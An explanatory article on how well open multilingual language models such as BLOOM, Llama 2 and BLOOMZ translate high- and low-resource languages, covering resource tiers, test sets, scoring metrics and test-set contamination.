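# How well open multilingual language models translate high- and low-resource languages, and what the gap means for access

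## Resource levels, test sets and translation scores

People use about 7,000 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on translation for 1,600 languages, cites estimates by SIL International that slightly less than half of humanity has one of the 20 largest as a native language, and that 88% speak one of the 200 largest as a first or second language. Translation software learns from text, so it has always worked best for the languages with the most text. In recent years large language models, many of which anyone can download, have taken over much of this work from systems built specifically for translation. They translate well among a few dozen languages. For the rest, translations range from usable to useless, and where a language falls in that range depends partly on which sentences researchers test and how they score the output.

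### Models that translate

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers pretrain it on very large collections of text, mostly web pages, to set its billions of numerical parameters, or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, whether or not its training text is public. Early examples include BLOOM, from the international BigScience project (2022), and Llama 2, from Meta (2023). Open weights matter for translation because a university or ministry can adapt the model to a language its developers neglected and run it without sending documents to a company.

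A multilingual language model can attempt a translation from a prompt, without special training. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and the sentence to translate, without examples. Alastruey and colleagues compared a dozen model families and gave most of them the same short prompt, which named the two languages, asked for only the translation, and told the model not to return the original text. Few-shot prompting puts a few translated sentences before the new one, and the model continues the pattern. The choice of prompt can change the results, and Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions or a few examples might have raised the rival models' scores in their comparison.

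M2M-100, which Facebook released in 2020 for 100 languages, and its successor NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 for about 200, are dedicated translation systems, built only to translate. Both are encoder–decoder networks, in which an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its content) and a decoder generates the translation from them. Developers train these systems on parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The user picks the target language by a code from a fixed list and can't select a language that isn't on it. To test NLLB-200 on such languages, Alastruey and colleagues had to enter the code of a related or neighbouring language.

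Users can ask a general-purpose model to translate into any language, but the model may not be able to write that language and may produce off-target output, meaning a translation in the wrong language. NLLB-200 is the usual baseline for open-weight models because it is free, covers many small languages and comes in a version with only about 3 billion parameters. Specialised translation models, such as Google's TranslateGemma, fall between general-purpose models and NLLB-200 because they are language models that developers have trained further, mainly to translate.

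### Resource levels

A language's resource level is the amount of usable training text it has. For translation, researchers mostly count sentence pairs. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB-200, classifies a language as low-resource if fewer than 1 million distinct, publicly available sentence pairs link it with any other language on the paper's list. Pairs with languages other than English count, which matters in countries where people translate mostly from French. The paper classifies 150 of its languages as low-resource.

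The label describes only translated text. Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Urdu each have more than 50 million speakers but are low-resource on the list, while Icelandic and Maltese, with roughly half a million speakers or fewer, are high-resource. Norwegian Bokmål is low-resource on the list but high-resource in *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a dataset in 50 European languages and regional varieties whose tiers reflect digital resources more broadly.

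The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) found no agreed number of sentence pairs below which a language counts as low-resource. Some early work set the threshold at 1 million pairs and later work at half a million, and researchers have used 100,000 for "extremely" low-resource languages. *ABAQUS* (2026), which presents a quantitative index of language resources, notes that the corpora of small languages contain a larger share of bad text, so raw counts overstate their resources.

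A single line is too coarse for a system that covers 1,600 languages. In their March 2026 paper, Alastruey and colleagues therefore use five tiers:

| Tier | Sentence pairs | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| High | more than 50 million | 26 |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million | 88 |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | 317 |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 | 1,563 |
| Zero | fewer than 1,000 | 4,420 |

The total includes every language for which the team had any text, even a few dictionary entries, and a language with two scripts generally counts twice. Only 114 languages pass the 1 million threshold. The other 6,300 make up the bottom three tiers, and "low-resource" without further qualification covers all of them.

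To set the cut-offs, the team plotted the quality of its own model's translations of Bible text in 1,560 languages against the number of sentence pairs for each language. Quality changed clearly at 1 million pairs and again at around 40,000, which is about the size of one Bible translation plus one other source. Above 50 million, most systems translate predictably well. The cut-offs are therefore based on one family of models and one kind of text, and a new corpus can move a language up a tier.

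Most languages that break the pattern have fewer than 1,000 pairs but still translate well. After inspecting them, the team suspected that they closely resemble a high-resource language and benefit from what the model learned from it. More rarely, a language with over 1 million pairs translates badly, possibly because its data is very poor or narrow, or because the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) handles its rare script badly. Some counts are also wrong, for instance where a corpus labels text in an Arabic dialect with a general code for Arabic.

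### Test sets

A test set pairs source sentences with human translations, called references, which researchers compare with a model's output. The most used test set for multilingual work is FLORES, which began with 101 languages and grew to about 200. Its 3,001 sentences come from English-language Wikimedia projects, a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction books for children) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professionals translated each sentence into every language, and independent reviewers checked the work. A language was included only if its translations scored at least 90% for quality. *No Language Left Behind* reports that the most common faults found in these checks were mistranslation and unnatural wording.

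The FLORES sentences were originally written in English, so their topics are those that interest writers of English Wikimedia pages. Translators tend to keep some of the English order and phrasing, so a Yoruba reference is probably more English-like than what a Yoruba writer would have produced independently. Translating from Yoruba to English is also likely easier on FLORES than in real use, because the Yoruba sentence was itself translated from English. The Tunisian and Mesopotamian Arabic versions are even further from natural usage, because translators adapted them from the Modern Standard Arabic version. Meta has also published two of the three parts of FLORES in full, so they can end up in the pretraining text of later models.

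Another Meta team designed *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) to correct these faults. Linguists wrote its sentences from scratch in seven languages other than English, including Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, and Egyptian Arabic was added later. The sentences form whole paragraphs, with notes on context, in eight domains that include dialogue, social media and how-to texts. Translators can start from whichever of these languages suits them, which helps because, the team notes, it is much easier to find people who speak Guarani and Spanish than people who speak Guarani and English. However, the test set is small, at 1,750 sentences, and skewed because linguists wrote it to a checklist of grammatical features. Several systems scored higher on it than on an older multi-domain test, which suggests that its sentences are easier.

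For most of the world's written languages neither set exists, and the Bible is the only option. Its numbered verses already line up across translations. Alastruey and colleagues set aside the Gospel of John for testing because it is the gospel least like the other three. But the Bible covers only one domain, often in old and formal language, and models have probably seen all of it in training. About 30% of the verses in John also closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. A good score on John is therefore weak evidence that a model can translate a text message.

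The number of language varieties that each set covers, by tier, shows why researchers put up with this:

| Tier | FLORES+ (the current FLORES) | BOUQuET | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Mid | 82 | 72 | 71 |
| Low | 73 | 79 | 172 |
| Extremely low | 31 | 48 | 1,289 |
| Zero | 3 | 53 | 4 |
| All | 213 | 275 | 1,561 |

### Scores that count matches

The oldest common score, BLEU, counts word sequences that the output shares with the reference. Let *p*ₙ be the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where a repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it. With *c* words in the output and *r* in the reference,

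$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ChrF++ compares sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, as well as single words and word pairs. *P* is the average, over these eight kinds of sequence, of the share of the output's sequences that the reference contains. *R* is the average share of the reference's sequences that the output contains. Then

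$$\text{ChrF++} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},\qquad \beta = 2$$

Setting β to 2 makes *R* count for more than *P*. Researchers usually multiply both scores by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The clinic opens at nine today" and a model produces "The clinic opens at ten today". Five of the six words match, three of the five word pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so the first factor is 1. The product of the four shares is 1/12, its fourth root is 0.537, and BLEU is 53.7. ChrF++ needs more counting:

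| Sequence | Shared | In the output | In the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| 2 characters | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 characters | 17 | 22 | 23 |
| 4 characters | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 characters | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| 6 characters | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| 1 word | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 words | 3 | 5 | 5 |

These give *P* = 0.742 and *R* = 0.717, and so a ChrF++ of 72.2. Both scores are respectable, even though the translation would send a patient to the clinic at the wrong hour.

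The same mistake in Swahili gives a BLEU score of zero. Swahili counts the hours of the day from about sunrise, so nine o'clock is "hour three". The reference is "Kliniki inafunguliwa saa tatu leo", and the output has *nne* (four) in place of *tatu* (three). Because "is being opened" is one word in Swahili, the sentence has only five words, and the wrong one leaves no four-word sequence intact, which makes *p*₄ zero. ChrF++ is 74.4, slightly higher than in English. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before they compute BLEU, so zeros are rare, but BLEU is still biased against languages with long words. In Thai or Chinese, which do not put spaces between words, BLEU also depends on the software that splits the text.

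ChrF++ is steadier across languages, so it is the main metric in work on low-resource ones, but its scores are not directly comparable between languages either. Chance matches earn some points, and the number depends on the script and typical word length. A model that returns the correct English sentence instead of the Swahili one still gets a ChrF++ of 10.4, partly because "clinic" and *kliniki* share letters. Scores of 40 into Swahili and 45 into Finnish therefore do not show that a model writes better Finnish than Swahili. Scores are safe to compare only between models tested on the same test set and translating into the same language.

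### Scores that a network learns

Matching also penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), from the translation company Unbabel, instead uses a neural network to estimate the score a human judge would give. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on many languages, turns the source, the output and the reference into the vectors *s*, *h* and *r*. A small network then computes the score from *h*, *r*, and the products and absolute differences of *h* with *s* and of *h* with *r*. Training minimises the squared error between these scores and human scores for the same translations.

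For 173,000 sentences, the human score was the amount of editing a person needed to correct the output, and for 12,000 it was a tally of errors weighted by severity. A variant of COMET trains on rankings, learning to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one. On English-to-Kazakh output, its agreement with human rankings was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for BLEU. For English to German the figures were 0.43 and 0.25.

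Human judgements of this kind exist for few languages. The 12 language pairs behind the error tallies all run from English into large languages such as German, Japanese and Turkish. To test how well such metrics work across languages, Alastruey and colleagues had people score translations in 161 directions from 1 to 5, and correlated those scores with the automatic ones. For xCOMET, a neural successor to COMET, the correlation was 0.60 between pairs of high-tier languages and 0.39 where neither language was in the high tier. For ChrF++, the figures were 0.42 and 0.39, so xCOMET's advantage disappears for the languages in which quality is most in doubt. The team's own metric, BLASER 3, had the highest correlation for these pairs, at 0.49, which is still a loose fit.

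When a model answers in the wrong language, a neural metric may give a high score to a fluent translation that a Swahili speaker cannot read. COMET can compare a source with its translation because XLM-RoBERTa learned to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in any language. For the same reason, the English sentence about the clinic lies close to its Swahili reference, whereas its ChrF++ score drops to 10.4.

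As a remedy, Alastruey and colleagues run each output through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, and multiply the score by the program's confidence that the output is in the requested language. Agreement with human judges rose from 0.32 to 0.39 for xCOMET without a reference, and from 0.45 to 0.48 with one. The correction depends on the accuracy of the identifier, and text in low-resource languages is also harder to identify. Closely related varieties remain a problem. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, models often wrote something nearer to Modern Standard Arabic. Human judges marked this down, but no automatic metric detected it.

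## BLOOM and Llama 2, language by language

Two early studies measured how well open-weight language models translate, language by language. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023) tested BLOOM, and *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs* (Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2. Both models are long out of date, but their developers published which languages were in the training text, so researchers could compare those lists with what the models could translate. They couldn't do this for the closed GPT models of the same period. The lists did not match the results well. BLOOM fails at one of its listed languages, and both models translate into some unlisted ones.

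### The BLOOM study

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. More than 1,200 people registered to take part in the project that built it, and a French public grant supplied the computing. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that the project began because only rich organisations could afford to train such models, most kept them private, and most of the models worked mainly in English. The training text, a corpus called ROOTS, covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the choice of languages followed the communities that joined, because the project wanted people who knew each language to help select its text. As a result, ROOTS includes Fon, Wolof and Kikuyu but not German or Japanese.

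Bawden and Yvon used three test sets. WMT14 consists of news articles, and they used its English–French part as a well-resourced pair and its English–Hindi part as a less well-resourced one. FLORES-101 let them test many more languages. DiaBLa contains informal written chats between English and French speakers who communicated through a translation system. They ran five sizes of BLOOM, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and wrote seven prompts. Some were full instructions, such as one that introduced the source text and ended with "a good French translation is:". The simplest gave only the name of each language, the source sentence and an equals sign. They scored the translations mainly with BLEU. For FLORES-101 they used a variant that first splits the text into pieces smaller than words, so that it also works for languages written without spaces.

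### Running on, and answering in the wrong language

Without examples in the prompt, BLOOM scored only 2.7 on FLORES from French to English and 3.4 from Hindi to English, but many of those outputs contained good translations.

In one case, the model translated a French sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell into reasonable English, then into Spanish, German, Italian and so on until it hit the length limit. In another, it correctly translated a sentence about tigers into English, then added several more facts about tigers in French. A pretrained model continues text, and nothing in the prompt marks where the translation should end. BLEU counts every extra word as an error.

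Bawden and Yvon fixed this with a simple rule: keep the output up to the first line break or the next language label, and discard the rest. The rule doesn't look at the reference translation, so anyone who deploys the model could apply it too. These are the FLORES scores of the largest BLOOM before and after truncation, without an example and with one:

| Direction | No example, raw | No example, truncated | One example, raw | One example, truncated |
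|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 2.8 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 49.3 |
| French to English | 2.7 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| English to Hindi | 1.3 | 7.7 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Hindi to English | 3.4 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 35.1 |

Truncation greatly improves Hindi to English but leaves English to Hindi at 7.7, because BLOOM often wrote in the wrong language. On the 2,507 WMT14 sentences from English to Hindi, a language-identification program classified 509 of the truncated outputs as something other than Hindi, 476 of them as English. In the opposite direction, only 38 outputs were not in English. Adding one example to the prompt reduced the 509 to 76, and adding five reduced it to 50. Output in the wrong language is therefore mostly a problem for people who want text in the smaller language.

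The wording of the prompt mattered a lot when it included no example. Across the seven prompts, the largest model's raw scores from English to French on WMT14 ranged from 3.0 to 22.0. The worst prompt was a question in English asking for the sentence's translation. With it, half of the outputs that should have been in French were not, and only ten of those that should have been in Hindi were. With one example, the range narrowed to between 27.8 and 36.4. Going from two examples to five raised scores little.

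An experiment with Bengali helps explain what the example does. Bawden and Yvon kept the task fixed, Bengali to English on FLORES, and changed only the language pair of the single example:

| Example in the prompt | Raw score | Truncated score |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali to English | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| English to Bengali | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Hindi to English | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| French to English | 17.2 | 29.7 |
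| French to Arabic | 8.4 | 28.0 |

The raw scores differ widely, but the difference almost disappears after truncation. The example seems mainly to show the model the format, including where to stop, rather than teach it much Bengali. The choice of example still matters somewhat, since even after truncation COMET is lower with the French–Arabic example (0.322) than with a Bengali–English one (0.444). Still, someone working with a language that has almost no translated sentences could probably use an example from a related language with more data and lose little quality. This result comes from one translation direction and one random draw of examples, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

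Examples can also mislead. The French word *glace* means both "ice cream" and "mirror". In one DiaBLa chat, one line is about ice cream to eat and the next is about a *glace* for looking at oneself. With the first line as its example, BLOOM translated the second as an ice cream to look at, but with an unrelated example it correctly wrote "mirror". In another chat the previous line helped, because it mentioned girls and led BLOOM to choose the feminine form of "they" in French. On average, using the previous line rather than a random one made no clear difference. From English to French, truncated BLEU rose from 37.6 to 38.5, while COMET fell from 0.634 to 0.614.

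Smaller versions of BLOOM translated worse into both French and Hindi, but the drop was proportionally larger for Hindi. With one example, averaged over the prompts, the version with 7.1 billion parameters scored 25.9 from English to French on WMT14, about four fifths of the largest model's 32.6. From English to Hindi it scored 5.9, less than half of the largest model's 12.9. The smallest version scored 3.6 for French and 0.2 for Hindi. A university that can only afford to run a small model therefore loses proportionally more translation quality in Hindi, where it has fewer alternatives, than in French.

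### Yoruba on the list, Italian off it

For a comparison with a dedicated translation system, Bawden and Yvon used published FLORES scores for a version of M2M-100 with 615 million parameters, which makes it almost 300 times smaller than BLOOM. BLOOM had one example in its prompt, and these are its raw scores:

| Language | From English: BLOOM | From English: M2M-100 | Into English: BLOOM | Into English: M2M-100 |
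|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 45.0 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 37.2 |
| Arabic | 28.2 | 17.9 | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| Bengali | 24.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Hindi | 27.2 | 28.1 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

BLOOM beats M2M-100 at translating into English from every language except Yoruba. When translating from English, its lead shrinks for smaller languages, and it trails by more than six points on Swahili. BLOOM seems considerably better at understanding Swahili than at generating it, which is unsurprising for a model whose training text was 30% English.

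The scores into English probably overstate how well BLOOM translates, though. FLORES makes this direction look too easy, as Bawden and Yvon also warn. BLOOM was probably also trained on some of the English reference sentences, since the sources that Laurençon and colleagues list for ROOTS include the English editions of Wikinews, Wikibooks and Wikivoyage, the sites that supplied the FLORES sentences. How much this raised its scores is unknown.

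FLORES also distorts comparisons between source languages. BLOOM scored 33.1 from Arabic to French but only 24.8 from Spanish to French, although Spanish is far closer to French and ROOTS contains more than twice as much Spanish as Arabic. After reading some of the sentences, Bawden and Yvon suspected that the cause was the Spanish translations, which were less literal than the French ones. For instance, where the English has "34 per cent", the Spanish has "one third". A model that translates the Spanish faithfully then loses points because the French reference follows the English more closely.

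None of this explains the poor results for Yoruba, which is one of BLOOM's 46 languages. BLOOM's score of 2.6 into Yoruba means that the output is meaningless, and its score into English is hardly better. Bawden and Yvon conclude that the result calls into question what it means to be a BLOOM language. M2M-100 also lists Yoruba and translates it just as badly.

They explain this by the scarcity of Yoruba and Swahili in the training data, with fewer than 50,000 tokens each. They give no source for that number, and it can't be right. Laurençon and colleagues report 89.7 million bytes of Yoruba and 236.5 million bytes of Swahili in ROOTS. BLOOM's training covered roughly 350 billion tokens from 1.6 trillion bytes of text, or about 4.6 bytes per token. At that rate, ROOTS holds around 20 million tokens of Yoruba and 50 million of Swahili, which is about 400 and 1,000 times the published figure.

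The broader point holds after the correction, because 90 million bytes is still less than 0.01% of the corpus. But BLOOM translates Swahili usefully and Yoruba not at all, even though ROOTS has only 2.6 times as much Swahili as Yoruba. The amount of training text alone doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

The kind of text may be one factor. Almost half of the Swahili came from five websites that the project picked out, while for Yoruba it picked out two, which supplied 6 million bytes. Related languages may also matter, since ROOTS includes 14 other Bantu languages but no close relative of Yoruba. Yoruba spelling may lower scores as well, because it marks tone with accents, and a word without the right accents doesn't match the reference. But that could only affect translation into Yoruba, and BLOOM fails in both directions. No one has tested these explanations against each other.

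Italian and Galician present the opposite case. Neither is on BLOOM's list, yet BLOOM translates both to and from other Romance languages:

| Direction | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| French to Italian | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| Italian to French | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| Portuguese to Galician | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| Galician to French | 33.8 | 37.1 |
| Galician to Catalan | 37.5 | 30.1 |

BLOOM scores lower than M2M-100 in every direction into Italian or Galician that the study covers, usually by five points or more. Its scores for these languages are still about ten times those for Yoruba.

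The contents of BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, explain much of the puzzle about Italian. The list records the languages the project set out to include, but web text is never perfectly sorted, so other languages get in too. Niklas Muennighoff, a BigScience researcher, estimated for Bawden and Yvon that Italian makes up about 0.33% of ROOTS. That would be some 5 billion bytes, or roughly 60 times as much text as there is in Yoruba.

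There is no such estimate for Galician. It is so close to Portuguese that BLOOM could translate it fairly well using only what it learned from Portuguese and Spanish, and ROOTS may also contain Galician pages labelled as one of those languages. The score could also overstate BLOOM's ability, because a Portuguese sentence shares many words and word endings with its Galician equivalent, so BLEU gives some credit for output in the wrong language. Bawden and Yvon report language identification only for the WMT14 outputs, so it is unclear how much of the "Galician" output was Galician.

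### Llama 2 on 41 languages

Diandaru and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 26 languages that Meta lists in its training text and 15 that it doesn't. Here too, the "unseen" languages may have appeared in training, because Meta's list leaves out languages that make up less than 0.005% of the text. The text runs to about 2 trillion tokens, so an unlisted language could have had up to 100 million, about five times what BLOOM had for Yoruba.

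The team translated FLORES sentences only out of English. Llama 2 was very likely trained on the Wikimedia pages that the English sentences come from, so scores for translation into English would be unreliable. They also skipped prompts without examples, because earlier work had shown that models often answer these in the wrong language. The main run used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with one example in each prompt.

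All 26 seen languages scored above 10 BLEU. The team chose that threshold because Google's guidance on BLEU describes translations that score below 10 as almost useless. Portuguese (43.2) and French (42.4) scored highest, followed by Swedish (37.7), Danish (36.2) and Catalan (35.9). Finnish (18.1), Japanese (17.0) and Korean (11.1) scored lowest.

Using one BLEU threshold for all target languages is questionable because BLEU is unfair to languages with long words. Korean has the lowest BLEU of the seen languages, far below Slovenian's 19.5, but on COMET-22, a later version of COMET, Korean scores 0.78 and Slovenian 0.77. Korean's last place may therefore be due as much to the metric as to the model.

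Only four of the unseen languages passed 10: Afrikaans (23.5), Galician (16.6), Macedonian (11.9) and Slovak (11.8). Each has a very close relative in the same script on Meta's list, namely Dutch, Portuguese, Bulgarian and Czech. But belonging to a well-represented family isn't enough. Icelandic scored 2.4, though it is a Germanic language in the Latin alphabet, like Swedish and Danish. Javanese scored 4.3, though Indonesian, a more distant relative, reached 31.2. Diandaru and colleagues suggest that the successes came from small unreported amounts of training text or from help from similar languages, but they can't separate the two explanations with their data. They also did not check the language of the outputs, so some of the Afrikaans may be Dutch.

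The team then tried to improve the 11 languages that fell below 10. They used a larger model with 13 billion parameters, a "chat" version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, and five examples instead of one:

| Language | 7B, one example | 7B, five examples | 7B chat, one example | 13B, one example | 13B chat, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 9.7 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.1 | 13.8 |
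| Javanese | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Georgian | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Icelandic | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Welsh | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Armenian | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Basque | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Telugu | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Tamil | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Igbo | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Sinhala | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

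Diandaru and colleagues conclude that model size helps most, and that it helps for every one of these languages. Size does help most on average: relative to the 7B model with one example, the 13B model gains 1.7 points, while chat tuning adds 1.1 and four more examples add 0.3. But Tagalog accounts for about a third of the gain from size. Without it, size adds 1.2 points and chat tuning 1.1, which is no real difference. For Javanese, the larger untuned model did worse when given one example. The effect of chat tuning is also harder to measure than the others, because the chat models surround their translations with remarks that the team had to strip out automatically.

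These differences probably don't matter to users. Tagalog is the only one of the 11 languages that reaches 10 in any version. Welsh has the next best result, 6.8, with the 13B model and five examples. Tamil and Telugu never get above 2.5. The team lacked the computing power to test the 70B version, and a larger jump in size might do more. In the versions they tested, neither prompting nor instruction tuning makes up for missing training text, so a developer who wants Llama 2 to write Tamil has to train it on Tamil.

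### Is English the best central language?

The Llama 2 paper correlates translation scores with the distances between languages to explore whether multilingual models would be better if English weren't at their centre.

The distances come from URIEL, a database that describes languages by their features. Diandaru and colleagues used five kinds: distance in the family tree, distance on the map, and differences in the set of sounds, in sound patterns (phonology) and in sentence structure (syntax). They took each of Llama 2's languages in turn as a candidate centre *A*. For every other language *i* in a group, they looked up its distance *d*ᵢ from *A* and its translation score *b*ᵢ, and computed the Pearson correlation:

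$$r_A=\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. A strongly negative value means Llama 2 translates better into languages closer to *A*. The paper interprets this as a sign that *A* is valuable and that text in *A* might help a model with many other languages.

Across all the languages in the study, syntactic distance from Swedish has a correlation of −0.67 with BLEU. Distance from Swedish or Catalan correlates with BLEU about as strongly as distance from English, although Llama 2's training data contained far less of either language. Among the unseen languages, those syntactically closer to Norwegian and Catalan tend to score better. Among the Germanic languages, scores are related to closeness to Dutch, Swedish, Catalan or Bulgarian, but hardly at all to closeness to English. Closeness to English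 has the strongest relationship with scores only among languages outside the Germanic, Romance and Slavic groups. The study suggests that models built around a language other than English could be a more efficient basis for multilingual use.

The evidence for this is weak, because the analysis computes many correlations over very few languages. Seven groupings of languages, five kinds of distance, about 27 candidate centres and two scores make roughly 1,900 coefficients. Even if there were no real relationships, around 95 of them would pass the usual 5% test of significance, and the paper describes no correction for this. The Germanic and Romance groups contain seven languages each, so a correlation within either group has to be stronger than about 0.75, positive or negative, to pass that test. The result that Bulgarian, a Slavic language, is a good centre for Germanic languages looks more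 like chance than a real linguistic relationship. The paper also leaves out positive correlations as hard to interpret, and a method that produces many such results probably also produces some that are easy to interpret but misleading.

The −0.67 correlation for Swedish is too strong to be an accident, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Most of Llama 2's listed languages are European, and languages with syntax like Swedish also tend to resemble English, Dutch and Danish. Distance from Swedish is therefore a fair proxy for distance from Llama 2's training text as a whole. The quantity of text in a language predicts BLEU nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.64 when measured by the number of Wikipedia articles. The study never varies distance while holding the quantity of text constant, so it can't separate their effects.

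BLEU also distorts the analysis, which compares scores across target languages. Finnish, Hungarian and Korean have long words, which lower their BLEU scores, and they also differ from Swedish in syntax. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if Llama 2 translated into all of these languages equally well. The paper repeats the analysis with COMET-22, which is less sensitive to word length, but concedes that this metric isn't equally reliable for all languages.

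The main limitation is that every score comes from one family of models, which was trained mostly on English text and was translating from English, so the study never varies the central language. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on text dominated by English, Swedish or Catalan and compare their translations into a common set of languages. That is expensive, and a small academic team understandably didn't do it. The correlations are a reasonable way to generate guesses about which language to collect text in next, which was the study's stated aim, but they aren't good evidence that English is the wrong central language.

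### Models that memorised the test

Both studies rely heavily on FLORES, which is a problem if a model has trained on it, as BLOOMZ has. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM further on xP3, a large collection of tasks with instructions. They wanted xP3 to cover all of BLOOM's languages, and for some of the smallest, such as Twi, they used only translations from the 200-language FLORES.

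Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*. They had the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ and Llama 3.1 translate 997 FLORES sentences between all pairs of 15 languages. Llama 3.1, the control, is similar in size and has no reported training on FLORES. BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. Llama 3.1 reached 30 to 40 in only a few translation directions.

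A score of 80 or 90 is implausible for any honest translator, since two good human translations of the same sentence rarely share that much wording. To make sure, Tan and colleagues gave BLOOMZ two other test sets, both based on the speech and writing of the Indian prime minister's office. These are the BLEU scores from English:

| Target language | FLORES | PMIndia | Mann-ki-Baat |
|---|---|---|---|
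| Tamil | 87.55 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Malayalam | 75.44 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Odia | 69.21 | 1.85 | 1.01 |

With scores this close to zero, BLOOMZ may often not have written in the requested language at all on the new sentences. Whatever the cause, its FLORES scores clearly come from memorization. Anyone who chose BLOOMZ for Tamil because of its FLORES score would have got a system that can't translate into Tamil.

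The leak also inflates scores in directions that the model never trained on, because FLORES contains the same sentences in every language. A model that memorised the Tamil version of a sentence while learning to translate from English can retrieve it when given the same sentence in French, and it needs to pick up only enough of the meaning to do so. The inflation therefore depends on the target language. Even from Ewe and Maori, which BLOOM never covered, BLOOMZ scored above 10 into a few of the memorised languages, higher than Llama 3.1.

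To show this under controlled conditions, Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages until it had memorised much of the material, then tested it on pairs without English, such as French to Tamil. BLEU rose in most of these directions, by up to 16 points, although the model had never trained on any of them. COMET fell in every direction except into Maori and Xhosa, where the model had started out so poor that it had little room to get worse. The training had damaged the translations even as it raised BLEU. Because this overtraining was deliberate and extreme, the effect would presumably be milder in a model that came across FLORES by accident in its pretraining text.

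Changing the source sentence doesn't reliably stop BLOOMZ from reproducing memorised translations. When the researchers replaced the original sources with rough machine translations of them, BLOOMZ still often produced the memorised Tamil. Some of the new sources shared almost no words with the originals, yet BLOOMZ still scored between 20 and 60. Names and numbers tended to survive in these garbled sources, so the researchers tried replacing them. BLOOMZ lost 5 to 10 points when they changed one name or number per sentence and 10 to 20 when they changed all of them. They propose these replacements as a way to detect memorisation.

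That proposal seems less convincing than the rest of the paper. The scoring still used the original references, which contain the old names, so even a perfect translation of the altered sentence would lose points. Llama 3.1, the uncontaminated control, lost about 5 and 10 points respectively. Only the difference between the models, which is fairly small, can indicate memorization. Testing on a second, unrelated set of sentences gave a much clearer result.

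This affects one of the comparisons in the BLOOM study. Besides M2M-100, Bawden and Yvon compared BLOOM with mT0, a 13-billion-parameter model that scored far higher than BLOOM on FLORES, with 67.7 from English to Hindi. They took its results as a sign of how much instruction tuning helps. But Muennighoff and colleagues made mT0 by training Google's mT5 on xP3, the same collection they used for BLOOMZ, and xP3 includes FLORES data.

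It isn't certain that mT0 trained on the very sentences that Bawden and Yvon used for testing, but the scores point strongly that way. The table gives truncated BLEU scores for each model in the setting that suited it better, which was no example for mT0 and one example for BLOOM:

| Direction | FLORES: mT0 | FLORES: BLOOM | WMT14: mT0 | WMT14: BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 55.3 | 49.3 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
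| French to English | 60.0 | 47.2 | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| English to Hindi | 67.7 | 29.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| Hindi to English | 59.5 | 35.1 | 26.1 | 25.0 |

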